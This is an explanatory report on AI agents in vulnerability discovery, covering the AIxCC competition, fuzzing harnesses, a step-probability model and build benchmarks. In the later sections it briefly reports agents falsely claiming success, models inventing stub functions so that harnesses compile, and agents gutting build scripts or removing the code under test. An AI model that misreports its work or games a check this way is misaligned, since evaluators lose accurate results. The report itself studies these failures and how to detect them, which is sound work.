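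The finalists found 22 bugs that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that gain. Some of these bugs needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form. Others were behind a check that random changes rarely satisfy, such as a regular expression or compression. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta-scan tasks, where the system was given the diff. The models' understanding of code clearly mattered, but these results do not show how often they would have found the same bugs without being told what had changed.

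### How the supplied harnesses shaped the designs

All seven systems ran fuzzers on the supplied harnesses in parallel. Six also used a model to write seed inputs, usually as Python scripts that generate the bytes. Early in a task, models read the harness code to work out what kind of input it expected. According to lkmidas, who drew on interviews with the other teams, Theori's system went further by having an agent write a function that turns meaningful values into the bytes the harness needs. For libswatch, such a function might take a width, a height and a list of runs and return a complete image file.

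The organisers kept the choice of projects secret, but five teams collected sample inputs from public sources before the final. Their systems then matched the samples to each harness, for example by its name or the format it seemed to accept. lkmidas's team built its collection from PoCs for old bugs in OSS-Fuzz projects. When a new project had no samples of its own, a model chose samples of a suitable file type.

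Team Atlanta combined as many methods as it could. ATLANTIS had several independent bug-finding modules that shared their inputs, so one could build on another's progress. Some used directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that come closer to a chosen place in the code. Others used concolic execution, which tracks how input bytes affect each decision in the program and calculates bytes that would lead to a different decision. Agents looked for suspicious code, tried to write an input that reached it, and then tried to make the code crash. When an attempt failed, the fuzzers could use its input as a starting point.

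Each method produced bytes for an existing harness. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the seven systems' bug-finding techniques does not list harness generation for any of them. The rules encouraged teams to use the existing harnesses, since a crash through a new one would have earned no points. Its absence from the comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the teams could have built a good harness generator.

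ATLANTIS won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Much of ATLANTIS's lead came from staying online. Trail of Bits's system stopped working after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three, so the ranking is a poor guide to which team was best at finding bugs.

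### Trouble with builds that already worked

With the supplied tooling, the systems did not have to get a project to compile for the first time, but builds still caused failures. In the semifinal, lkmidas's team scored nothing on some tasks because build errors stopped its whole system. To prepare for the final, the team collected more than 200 known bugs from over 80 OSS-Fuzz projects but could use only about 80 of them, from around 40 projects. Some projects compiled only with the copy of the source that OSS-Fuzz fetched itself, and others failed with the organisers' modified base images.

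Unusual projects also caused problems in the final. PDFBox downloaded its own copy of the Java fuzzer Jazzer, bypassing the tools the systems had installed. A task based on the image library libavif started its fuzzer in a non-standard way. Wireshark had 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a server's disk or memory. Building Wireshark also took most of the 30 minutes that ATLANTIS allowed for patching each bug.

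Even with a correct build, a system could miss a bug by choosing the wrong sanitizer. The planted bug in dav1d was a signed integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer does not detect, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it. One bug in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input up to 100 times, but systems that ran an input only once discarded valid PoVs.

The supplied harness could also hinder the search for bugs. A single PDFBox harness gave access to six planted bugs, four that made the program hang and two that exhausted its memory. Once a fuzzer found one of the easy hangs, it kept triggering it and could not explore the code beyond. A researcher free to write harnesses might have written one that avoided the hang, but in the final the crash had to come through the supplied harness.

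### The five tasks without harnesses

The organisers did include tasks for which they supplied no harness. DARPA called them "unharnessed challenges" and placed them under unscored research. Zhang and colleagues name five: the FreeRTOS kernel, jt808, lwIP, OpenSSL and sms4j. OpenSSL also appeared among the scored tasks, with 30 harnesses.

A system had to instrument the project, making the code testable without an existing harness. It could then send its results to a separate server that did not affect its score. The same server accepted experiments on the scored projects, such as new harnesses for code that the supplied ones did not cover. The guide does not specify how much build tooling the unharnessed tasks included.

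Teams had little reason to take part, since doing so was voluntary, earned no points and had no separate budget. Most teams had model credits to spare, so the work of building and testing another component may have discouraged them more than the cost of running it.

At least one team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, had prepared for unharnessed tasks. Zhang and colleagues list one strategy for them among the 23 in the team's system, FuzzingBrain, but do not report how it performed and leave the five tasks out of their analysis. DARPA had promised to publish the teams' results on unscored research in the competition archive, but neither the archive's main page nor DARPA's announcement of the winners gives any results for these tasks. It is therefore unknown how many teams attempted them, whether any system produced a working harness, and whether any found a bug that way.

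AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* lists SHERPA (Security Harness Engineering for Robust Program Analysis) separately from the seven competing systems. SHERPA generates harnesses for entry points that an attacker can control, so it covers two of the steps that the scored tasks left out.

*HarnessAgent* (2025) examined SHERPA and two other model-based generators on internal functions in 29 large C projects. It looked separately at how each tool wrote, compiled, repaired and checked harnesses, and found problems that made the results unreliable. Internal functions are a hard test for SHERPA, which was designed around outside input, so the study does not show how well it works on the entry points it was made for.

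### The released systems outside the competition

All seven teams released their code, but the systems depended on competition infrastructure that no longer exists. In the final, they ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task. OSS-CRS, a framework from Georgia Tech, is meant to make them usable elsewhere. It lets people run several systems on the same source code under a spending limit. Its developers moved ATLANTIS to the framework and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

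The results show that the winning system can find new bugs in current software without the organisers' planted flaws or cloud accounts. However, all eight projects still had OSS-Fuzz builds, which included build scripts and harnesses, so the results do not show that the system can start from a repository without them.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has since reported a larger total of 25 vulnerabilities, which Team Atlanta found with OSS-CRS in 16 projects, including PHP and the memory cache memcached. Maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more. OpenSSF also reports that 42-b3yond-6ug extended its system and found twelve vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components. The organisers had dropped the kernel from the final, so this work went beyond the format the team had built its final system for.

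### The case for supplying harnesses, and the case against

The organisers had a practical reason to rely on OSS-Fuzz. Turning each repository into a challenge for the semifinal had taken considerable engineering work, according to Zhang and colleagues. OSS-Fuzz gave the organisers a common format for dozens of projects, and the teams could prepare for that format without knowing which projects would appear.

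Shared harnesses also let the organisers score and compare the systems automatically. Every PoV was an input to a program that all the teams had, so the organisers could rerun it and test any team's patch against every other team's crashes. If each team had written its own harnesses, someone would have had to judge whether each one used the library properly. Because there were penalties for inaccuracy and points fell by the hour, those judgements could easily have decided the ranking.

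However, the rule removed much of the work that makes a new project hard to test. The organisers chose projects for their importance to critical infrastructure and health care, then worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add priority projects that OSS-Fuzz did not yet support. They did this before timing began, so a system's time and cost in the final do not include it. DARPA's average of about $152 per successful submission is therefore not the price of finding or fixing a bug in an unprepared project.

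The rule also meant that a flaw in code no harness reached earned no points in the final, even if an attacker could reach that code. A team that spent months on harness generation would have gained no points from it and had less time to make its system reliable. Zhang and colleagues list harness generation and support for arbitrary build systems among the directions for future competitions, under the heading "full autonomy".

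## Estimating how much of the work these steps make up

The AIxCC final left out two large jobs, compiling an unfamiliar project and writing a harness. A reproduction task also leaves out most of the search for the faulty code. The share of the work these steps make up depends on how one measures it. One could count the hours a researcher spends on each step, or have the agent do a step itself and see how far its success rate falls.

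A step's share of the work can look very different when measured by the hours it takes a person than when measured by how often it makes an agent fail. Getting an old project to compile might take a person three days of hunting for missing packages, while an agent left running overnight might manage it nearly every time. Choosing which file to study might take a person only an afternoon but be where most of an agent's attempts go wrong. A manager planning a security team's time needs the hours, while someone predicting from a benchmark score how many new bugs an agent will find needs the success rates.

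### How people get on with fuzzers

Studies of people learning to fuzz give some idea of how long these steps take. *A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2021) tested the two tools with 32 master's students in computer science and six players of Capture the Flag hacking contests. Most participants could run the Clang Static Analyzer, which looks for faults without running the program, but they had severe trouble getting libFuzzer to run at all.

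Plöger, Meier and Smith (2023) then compared libFuzzer with AFL, another popular fuzzer. Each of 47 computer science students worked for up to 20 hours. Only 17 (36 percent) finished all the tasks, and even they found some of the necessary steps complex and confusing. AFL did better overall, possibly because it can start from any program that reads a file. With libswatch, a student could run AFL on swatch2png and put off writing a harness.

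Inexperience may explain part of these results, but probably not all of them. Plöger repeated the comparison with freelance developers in *On the Usability of Coverage-Based Fuzzing of C/C++ Programs*, and the results supported the earlier ones. Plöger also found no evidence of a practical difference between developers fuzzing their own code and leaving it to others. If that holds more widely, much of the difficulty comes from the tools rather than unfamiliar code, and a ready-made build and harness would save time even for a project's own developers.

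A completion rate doesn't show how many hours each step takes. According to *The Human Side of Fuzzing* (2024), research led by fuzzing experts has focused on making the tools faster and more thorough, leaving a gap in knowledge about the problems developers face when they adopt them.

### Two weeks of bug hunting

In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues come closest to timing the whole process. In November 2019, they had two teams of six US Cyber Command staff look for bugs in a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Each team spent one week on just two programs, the web server uhttpd and the remote-login server dropbear. In the other week, the team could choose from about 1,000 other packages, and its leader encouraged members to give up quickly and pick targets they could finish in two hours. The teams did the two weeks in opposite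 orders.

About once an hour, everyone reported how many minutes they had spent on harnesses, tools and research. People with the wide choice of targets spent significantly more time on harnesses and tools. But the published results include only the significance tests, not the average number of minutes, and the survey had no separate question about compiling. None of these studies breaks down the hours from download to confirmed bug.

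The number of harnesses allows a rough estimate of how much of the work these steps make up. Nosco and colleagues also ran every harness three times for 24 hours and counted the distinct bugs in each run.

| Team and targets | Harnesses | Person-days per harness | Distinct bugs in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, two fixed programs | 8 | 3.0 | 3, 2 and 3 |
| Team B, two fixed programs | 12 | 2.0 | 4, 4 and 4 |
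| Team A, free choice | 42 | 0.6 | 31, 23 and 40 |
| Team B, free choice | 61 | 0.4 | 42, 49 and 40 |

The person-days are calculated by division, assuming that six people worked four days a week. They overstate the time spent writing harnesses because they also include all the team's other work, such as reading, compiling and abandoned attempts.

When the two teams could choose their own targets, together they wrote about five times as many harnesses and found about eleven times as many bugs. The fixed programs were harder than the average package, as Nosco and colleagues acknowledge, and a thousand packages contain more bugs than two. They argue that this supports their case, because real systems offer the same choice of targets and a team that commits to one target gives up that choice. The hours needed to write a harness therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher may abandon a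 difficult program, an option that an agent doesn't have when an evaluation assigns it a single project.

Comparing the time needed for harness writing and for reproduction supports only a guess that preparation can take days. Each harness took two or three days, while human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability in the research that Wang and colleagues cite. On those figures, preparation would take several times as long as reproduction. But the people and the programs were different, and eight of the 15 applicants for the Cyber Command experiment had less than a year's hacking experience.

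Some of the labour came from builds that worked only for the person who made them. In a pilot study, the hackers passed their harnesses to a colleague on a separate network, who sometimes couldn't reproduce them, and each failure led to several hours of rework. Nosco and colleagues then required a tested Dockerfile with every harness, much as OSS-Fuzz requires one for every project. A benchmark that supplies a working container also spares the agent from fixing such builds.

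### Slow by hand, quick by machine

Hours can be a very misleading measure of how much of the work harness writing makes up. Sherman and Nagy write that often only a library's maintainers know it well enough to write a thorough harness. Their program, OGHarn, starts with only the library's header files, tries combinations of function calls, and keeps those that compile, run properly and reach new code. For many libraries, it produced a set of valid harnesses in as little as an hour.

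Across 20 libraries, OGHarn's harnesses covered a median of 14 percent more code than the harnesses developers wrote for OSS-Fuzz. They exposed 41 new vulnerabilities, compared with 11 for the developers' harnesses. Fifteen of the bugs OGHarn found were in four libraries that previously had no harness. So existing harnesses miss code that an automatic method can reach, even though they take people much time and knowledge to write.

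Language models can also write harnesses. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an improved generator on 243 functions from OSS-Fuzz projects. Within three attempts, it wrote a successful harness for 87 percent of the C functions and 81 percent of the C++ functions.

Those rates apply to functions the researchers had already chosen, in projects that already had build tooling. In a preliminary study of older generators, Yang and colleagues dropped one project, spdk, because its fuzzers would not build. An agent starting from an unprepared repository would have to solve that problem before it could write a harness.

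### Multiplying the steps

To find a bug by the fuzzing route, an agent has to succeed at every step. Its chance of doing so is the product of its chances at each one:

P(bug) = P(build) × P(right code | build) × P(valid harness | code) × P(trigger | all three)

The vertical bar means "given". P(build) is the chance that the agent compiles the project with a sanitizer. P(right code | build) is the chance that it then chooses code that contains the bug. P(valid harness | code) is the chance that, after both steps, it writes a harness that reaches that code and uses the library properly. P(trigger | all three) is the chance that it then produces an input that makes the program fail.

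As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of compiling a project, a 0.4 chance of then choosing the right code, a 0.7 chance of writing a valid harness for that code, and a 0.8 chance of triggering the bug with that harness. Out of 1,000 projects, it would compile 900, choose the right code in 360, write a valid harness in 252, and trigger the bug in about 202. Its overall success rate would be about 0.20, even though it succeeds at three of the four steps at least 70 percent of the time.

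A reproduction benchmark supplies the build, the harness and usually the location of the bug, so its score estimates only the last factor. The agent in the example would score about 80 percent on such a benchmark, four times its success rate from a bare repository. If its score rose to 100 percent, its success rate from a bare repository would rise only to about 25 percent, because the other three factors would not change.

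Real scores are only a rough estimate of even the last factor. Bugs that a fuzzer has already triggered may be easier than those that remain. A detailed description, such as the MNG bug's, also helps with the triggering step.

Adding invented hours to the same example shows how the two measures differ. The last column gives the agent's overall success if someone else completes that one step for it.

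| Step | Person's hours | Share of hours | Agent's chance at this step | Overall success with this step supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the project | 16 | 40% | 0.9 | 22% |
| Choose the right code | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 50% |
| Write a valid harness | 12 | 30% | 0.7 | 29% |
| Trigger the bug | 8 | 20% | 0.8 | 25% |

Compiling takes the most hours, but giving the agent a ready-made build would raise its success rate only from 20 to 22 percent. Pointing the agent to the right code would save a person only four hours but would raise the agent's success rate to 50 percent.

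An evaluator can estimate these effects for a real agent by running it on the same targets with and without one of the aids. The result is easier to apply to other settings as a ratio than as a difference in percentage points. With every aid in place, the example agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, and removing the harness lowers that to 56 percent, a drop of 24 points. If the agent already has to compile the project and choose the code, removing the harness lowers its success rate from about 29 to 20 percent, a drop of only 9 points. In both cases, the agent keeps 70 percent of its successes.

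CyberGym provides one real pair of this kind. GPT-4.1 succeeded about 37 percent as often without the bug description as with it. The similarity to the 0.4 in the example is a coincidence, because the description gave the model more than the bug's location.

For harness writing, the 87 percent that Yang and colleagues report could serve as a first estimate of the factor. If it applied to an agent's real targets, a supplied harness would raise overall success by only about 15 percent of its previous value. The true effect could be larger, because Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes invent a fake version of a missing function to make a harness compile, and checks that miss this can overstate a generator's success.

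### Steps that depend on each other

The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for an agent that makes one attempt by the fuzzing route. The result can be wrong when an evaluator multiplies the build rate from one benchmark by the harness rate from another. A project that is hard to compile may also be hard to understand and to harness, and average rates don't show this.

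For example, suppose half of all projects are easy and half are hard. The agent's chances at the four steps are 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 on the easy projects, and 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on the hard ones. The averages are again 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to 20 percent. But the agent finds the bug in 49 percent of the easy projects and 6 percent of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is about 27 percent.

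The product of the averages can also be too high. This happens if the code with the most bugs tends to be in projects that nobody has managed to build for fuzzing, because the code an agent does manage to compile will then mostly have fewer bugs.

A problem at one step can also look like a problem at another. Yang and colleagues found that existing harness generators can't distinguish harness mistakes from build configuration faults, so the model keeps changing code that didn't cause the failure. SHERPA, which leaves compiling and repairs to an agent, produced only nine successful harnesses for 85 functions, partly because build errors were frequent and the agent tended to reuse the project's original fuzzer. Someone reading only the final count might blame all the failures on poor harness writing.

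### Retries and other routes

The formula also describes a single attempt, but agents and people usually get several. If the example agent made three independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, it would succeed at least once about 49 percent of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misses a file once is likely to miss it again.

Retries help most where a failure is obvious. A compiler prints an error when a build fails, and coverage data shows when a harness never reaches its target. A fuzzer on bug-free code keeps running, and the agent can't easily tell whether it has chosen the wrong code or needs to wait longer. More attempts would probably raise the chances of a working build and a valid harness more than the chance of choosing the right code. The 87 percent success rate for harnesses already counts any success within three attempts.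 If those attempts were independent, each would need only about a 49 percent chance of success to produce that rate.

Human researchers go back and forth in much the same way. Nosco and colleagues based their process on an earlier study of hackers and software testers by Votipka and colleagues. In this process, a hacker who gets stuck working out how to feed input to a program goes back to studying the program. A beginner who is still stuck passes the notes to someone more experienced and starts on another target. A formula with four steps in a fixed order doesn't account for returning to earlier steps, handing off work or switching targets.

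An agent may also find the bug without a harness, as Mythos Preview could. Once the example agent has chosen the right code, the harness route works 56 percent of the time. Suppose it could also find the bug half the time by reading the code and running the ordinary program on a malformed file. If the two routes were independent, at least one would work 78 percent of the time, and overall success would rise from 20 to 28 percent. So a low harness-writing score is weaker evidence against an agent that reads code well.

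Open-ended discovery raises the figure further, because the agent can succeed by looking in any of several places. If a project has bugs in several files, the agent's chance of choosing a suitable file might be 0.8 instead of 0.4, which alone would double its overall success rate to 40 percent. The Cyber Command teams had even more choice, since any bug in any of about 1,000 packages would count. Multiplying the step probabilities for one intended bug can therefore give a much lower figure than the rate at which an agent finds any new bug.

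However, the formula can also overstate success in a real search, because the current version of a well-tested library may have no bug that the agent can find. The formula also ends at the crash, so it leaves out the work of deciding which crashes matter. In later projects by Nosco and colleagues, one application produced thousands of crashes. They had few people to sort them and were still looking for a way to do it.

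## Compiling an unfamiliar project

The 90 percent compile rate in the worked example above was invented. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) measured a real rate for C and C++ code. Its best agent fully built 67.6 percent of a set of projects that people had already managed to build. Under a looser check, the same agent would have scored 85.2 percent.

### From the README to a compiled program

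The first step is to find out how the developers build the project. Of the 148 repositories in Build-Bench, 136 have written instructions, but these may be in a subfolder or on a separate website rather than in the main README. OSS-Build-Agent, by Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, starts with the README and has a model follow up to three links at a time, for at most three rounds. When the instructions were on another website, even the best model reached the right page for only five of 18 projects.

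Good instructions help a lot. With OpenAI's o3-mini as its model, OSS-Build-Agent fully built 48.0 percent of the projects from the README alone, 63.1 percent when it could search for instructions, and 68.2 percent when it was given the correct ones. Even then, it failed to fully build nearly a third of the projects.

Next, the agent identifies the build system, the software that decides which files to compile and in what order. Make reads a file called `Makefile`, CMake reads `CMakeLists.txt`, and Autotools usually provides a script called `configure`. About 60 of the Build-Bench projects use Make, about 60 use CMake, 29 use Autotools, and 10 have no explicit build system. Some projects support several build systems, but agents sometimes gave up after trying only one. They also failed for trivial reasons. One agent ran CMake in a project's top folder and gave up when CMake couldn't find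 `CMakeLists.txt`, which was in the `src` subfolder.

The agent then installs the project's dependencies, the other software that the project needs. When one is missing, the compiler error usually names a missing file, and the agent has to work out which package contains it. On Ubuntu, for example, `png.h` is in `libpng-dev`. If a library is the wrong version, the agent has to install another version or adapt the code to the one it has. Missing packages and mismatched versions were the most common cause of failure in Build-Bench.

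Compiling can produce a very long log in which one early mistake causes many later errors. In the blitz3d-ng project, Git refused to fetch part of the source code because a different user owned the folder. The build later stopped with the message that there was no rule to make the target `install`. An agent can't fix the build by working on the `install` error alone, because the missing source code caused it.

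### The second build, with a sanitizer

A sanitizer catches errors only in code that the compiler has instrumented, so its options have to reach every compile command in the project. OSS-Fuzz puts these options in environment variables. Comments in the OSS-Fuzz build script for QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, describe the usual pattern, in which the script builds the project, then compiles each harness with `$CXX $CXXFLAGS` (the C++ compiler and its options) and links it to the project's library.

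Some projects ignore these variables. Suppose libswatch's Makefile contains the line `CFLAGS = -O2`, which sets the options for C code. Make gives that line priority over the environment, so the library compiles without AddressSanitizer and without an error message. The fuzzer still runs, but a small overflow in the run decoder may go unnoticed. Searching the compiled library for names beginning with `__asan` would find none, which would reveal the mistake.

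A sanitizer can also break a build that otherwise works. Many projects compile a small helper program and run it during the build to generate more source code. If libswatch produced its colour table this way and the helper leaked a few bytes, nobody would notice the leak in an ordinary build. With AddressSanitizer, the helper would report it and exit with an error, and Make would stop. The researcher would have to compile the helper without the sanitizer or switch off leak detection during the build.

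MemorySanitizer requires even more work because it raises false alarms when a program uses uninstrumented libraries. A researcher who uses it may also have to compile several unfamiliar dependencies from source.

AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer also need separate builds. The FuzzingBrain system compiles every harness once for each of three sanitizers. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), dropbear's 17 harnesses therefore become more than 50 programs.

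### Old code on a new system

Old revisions are harder to compile because libraries and compilers have changed since they were written. One Build-Bench project, hed, is about ten years old and uses version 3 of the image library OpenCV. Version 4 removed some constant names that hed uses, so the project no longer compiles on a recent Ubuntu without changes. The agent identified the problem from the error messages, replaced the old names with the new ones and completed the build.

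An alternative is to use an operating system from the same period as the code, but then the agent itself may not run. Shi and colleagues had this problem when they built CyberGym-E2E. Modern scaffolds typically need a version of GLIBC, the standard C library on most Linux systems, newer than 2.28, but many of the old bugs came from much older systems, such as Ubuntu 16.04. The researchers therefore reproduced each of these bugs in its original environment first, then moved the project to a newer system and checked that the PoC still crashed the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

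The check is necessary because a newer library or a change to the source could remove the bug. Someone looking for an unknown bug has no PoC to check with, but usually works on the current version, which is more likely to compile on a current system. Old systems mainly matter to people who make benchmarks from old bugs or test abandoned software.

### Agents on a random sample of projects

CompileAgent, an earlier system for compiling repositories, came with a benchmark of 100 well-known GitHub projects. They averaged more than 8,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. On GitHub, 99.88 percent of C and C++ projects have fewer than 500 stars.

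To get a more typical sample, Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues filtered out coursework, copies of other repositories and projects with fewer than 50 stars, then drew 385 at random. Human experts tried to build each one and kept 148. The other 237 included some whose errors the experts couldn't fix, but also projects that were for other operating systems, had nothing substantial to compile or were missing files, so the 38 percent they kept is not a success rate for people.

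For each project they kept, the researchers listed the program files that a correct build should produce and recorded where the instructions were. This labelling took 12 graduate students roughly 150 hours, or about an hour per project. All the students had more than three years' experience in systems research.

Each method started in a fresh Ubuntu 22.04 container with few packages installed. The table gives each method's success rate, in percent, under three rules. CompileAgent has no published figure for the loosest rule.

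| Method | Any compiled file | At least one expected file | All expected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHCC, a tool with fixed rules | 30.2 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt without feedback | 64.9 | 39.9 | 37.2 |
| CompileAgent with GPT-4o | — | 56.8 | 50.7 |
| OSS-Build-Agent with GPT-4o, average of three runs | 70.2 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| OSS-Build-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.2 | 73.0 | 67.6 |

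CompileAgent had built 89 percent of the popular projects in its own benchmark, but it built only about half of these. OSS-Build-Agent did about as well with the same model, so the drop probably has more to do with the projects than with any weakness particular to CompileAgent. Popular projects tend to have better instructions, and a model's training data may also include the steps for building them.

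A researcher testing FFmpeg or OpenSSL can therefore expect a rate closer to the popular set's. The random sample is a better guide for obscure libraries that nobody has fuzzed.

Feedback from failed attempts greatly raises the build success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fully built 37.2 percent of the projects when it had to write all its commands in advance, and 67.6 percent when it could search for instructions, read the errors and try again. *CXXCrafter* (2025) also found that plain prompting worked for only about 30 percent of projects.

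Starting the build again from scratch also helps. In three separate runs with GPT-4o, OSS-Build-Agent fully built 45.6, 54.7 and 58.8 percent of the projects, but 65.5 percent were built in at least one run. An attempt took about five minutes and cost 34 cents, so a second or third is practical if the evaluator can recognise a failure.

### When a finished build isn't finished

For the best agent, about a fifth of the builds that looked complete lacked at least one expected program, and most of those contained none. A failed build often leaves intermediate files behind. A project may also include a copy of another library, which compiles before the main program fails. A judge that looks only for a compiled file would accept the build in either case.

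The looser rule also hides differences between methods, because it inflates every method's results and inflates those of weak methods most. Under the looser rule, a single attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to do about three-quarters as well as the best agent, but it does little more than half as well when every expected file has to be present. GHCC loses two-thirds of its apparent successes under the stricter rule.

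The list of expected files is a much better test, but a file can have the right name and still not work. *Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write build recipes for Nix, a package manager that runs each build in isolation and requires every dependency to be declared. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent's packages built in 95.3 percent of 466 tasks. When the researchers checked 100 packages by hand, only 47 percent of those that built worked correctly. That share rose by 35 percentage points after another stage, in which a model could run the packages in a virtual machine and suggest corrections.

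An agent's own account of whether it succeeded is also unreliable. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) had agents install an analysis tool and run it on a project. Some agents declared success when the tool had only printed its version number or processed a small example file. On curl, one agent obtained a correct report with three warnings but concluded from an outdated status message that the environment had failed.

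To catch such errors, Bouzenia and colleagues rebuilt each agent's setup and compared its output with a reference they had made by hand. They looked for the expected files, for names and paths from the project, and for signs of progress such as growing fuzzer coverage.

Another model can do some of this checking if it is separate from the agent that did the work. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to look for faults in a finished environment and another to test each reported fault by running its own commands. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge 460 runs, and it agreed with human experts on 98 percent of them. The model was judging whether the project's tests had run to the end, which is a fairly clear question. Deciding whether a build still contains all the code worth attacking would be harder.

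### Losses while making CyberGym-E2E

Agents can have trouble even with projects that already compile. Shi and colleagues had about 1,200 candidate bugs for CyberGym-E2E after checking the builds and PoCs. An agent then had to find, build and run each project's own tests. Only about 800 candidates remained, mainly because the agent couldn't solve compilation problems, couldn't find the tests or changed the build scripts too much. Human experts then rejected 26 percent of these, which left the original 615 tasks.

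The loss of a third doesn't measure how often compiling a project for fuzzing fails, because tests often need packages that the OSS-Fuzz script doesn't install, and a researcher can look for bugs without running the tests. But the agent started with a working build, which someone with only the repository wouldn't have. The losses still add to the benchmark's bias towards projects that are easy to build.

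### Results since Build-Bench

Newer agents have much higher reported success rates, but they worked on different projects and under different rules. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2025, and *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a Microsoft system that works across several languages and operating systems.

| Agent and model | Projects | What counts as success | Success rate |
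|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Builder, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 334 issues from 40 repositories, nine languages | A test fails before the bug fix and passes after it | 37.7% |
| EnvPilot, DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 112 cases, nine languages | The project's tests run to the end | 75.0% |
| RepoLaunch | Several languages and operating systems | The project builds | 78% |
| SetupX, Qwen3.5-Plus | 100 Python repositories | The judge upholds no setup fault | 92% |
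| AnalysisAgent, Gemini 3 Flash | 35 pairs of a tool and a C, C++ or Java project | Correct analysis output, checked by hand | 94% |
| Vibenix, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 466 packages, about half in Python | The package builds | 95.3% |

The 37.7 percent in the first row is low partly because the agent also had to write a test that reproduced a particular bug. Errors in building the container stopped about 36 percent of attempts on average across the models, and C and C++ were among the harder languages. Agents also submitted answers that were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, submitted an answer for 47 percent of the issues and succeeded on 36 percent.

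The EnvPilot paper dates from 2026, but its agent runs on a model from early 2025. The agent stores solutions from earlier builds and looks up those that seem relevant. This raised its overall score from 62.5 to 75 percent, but its score on the 25 C and C++ projects fell from 68 to 60 percent, a difference of only two projects. Chen and colleagues suggest that old solutions are easier to misapply in these languages because their tools vary so much. With 15 stored solutions per task instead of ten, the score was 80 percent.

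RepoLaunch's success rate depends heavily on the rules and projects used to test it. An earlier version averaged under 9 percent in the tests by Fu and colleagues and 55 percent on EnvPilot's benchmark, while Li and colleagues report 78 percent. The models and RepoLaunch itself also improved, which explains part of the difference.

AnalysisAgent's result is the best evidence that agents have improved on C and C++, because 20 of its 35 tasks used projects in those languages and the researchers checked the results by hand. But the five projects, which include curl and ImageMagick, are well-known command-line programs with clear instructions, so they resemble CompileAgent's set of popular projects more than Build-Bench's random sample. The agent's design also matters, since the best older agent succeeded on 77 percent of the tasks with the same model.

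Build-Bench's 67.6 percent is therefore probably too low for current agents, although we can't tell from these results by how much. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are smaller, cheaper models, and stronger ones may do better. The invented 0.9 in the worked example now looks reasonable for a popular, maintained project, but is less certain for an old or poorly documented one.

### Writing the OSS-Fuzz files from scratch

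No score in the table measures turning a bare repository into an OSS-Fuzz project, including writing the harness. The closest are AnalysisAgent's results on five tasks with the fuzzer AFL++, in which it had to install the fuzzer, compile the project and start fuzzing. With Gemini 3 Flash, it failed two of its 35 tasks overall, so it succeeded on at least three of these five.

Bouzenia and colleagues then ran some of these setups for longer. AFL++ found a previously unknown defect in masscan, a network scanner. KLEE, which calculates inputs to explore different paths through a program, found another in the analysis program radare2. In both cases, an agent had done all the setup, from the source repository to a working bug-finding tool.

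The benchmark uses command-line programs so that the agent doesn't have to write a harness, and it leaves out AddressSanitizer. A library such as libswatch would need both a harness and AddressSanitizer. Fuzzing the swatch2png converter would miss any library function that the converter never calls.

xingyaner's *OSS-Fuzz Autonomous Fuzz Build Repair Agent* describes a tool that repairs broken builds of existing OSS-Fuzz projects. Its checks require the build to produce runnable programs and the fuzzer to keep executing inputs during a 45-second trial. An agent writing a new build script could use the same checks, since they don't depend on an earlier version. However, they would still accept a working fuzzer that targets the wrong part of the project.

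### Signs of a bad build

A build used for bug-finding has to contain the code that might be faulty, but an agent trying to get rid of a build error can easily remove that code. Suppose libswatch has an optional module for compressed files that needs zlib. If zlib is missing, the `configure` script may leave the module out and finish normally. The agent could also disable the module to get past a compiler error. Either way, the fuzzer couldn't find bugs in the module.

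| Problem | Why it looks like success | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a bundled library compiled | The folder contains new compiled files | Look for the programs the project should produce, such as swatch2png |
| An optional feature is off | The program starts and handles simple files | Read the `configure` summary and try a file that needs the feature |
| The agent edited the source and removed the bug | The project compiles without errors | Compare the source with the original and run a known PoC, if there is one |
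| The sanitizer options never reached the library | The fuzzer runs and reports nothing | Search the library for `__asan`, then add a deliberate overflow to a test copy |
| The tool ran on an example file | It exits normally and produces output | Look for the project's own files and functions in the output |
| The build works only in the agent's container | Everything runs while the agent is there | Rebuild from the Dockerfile in a fresh container |

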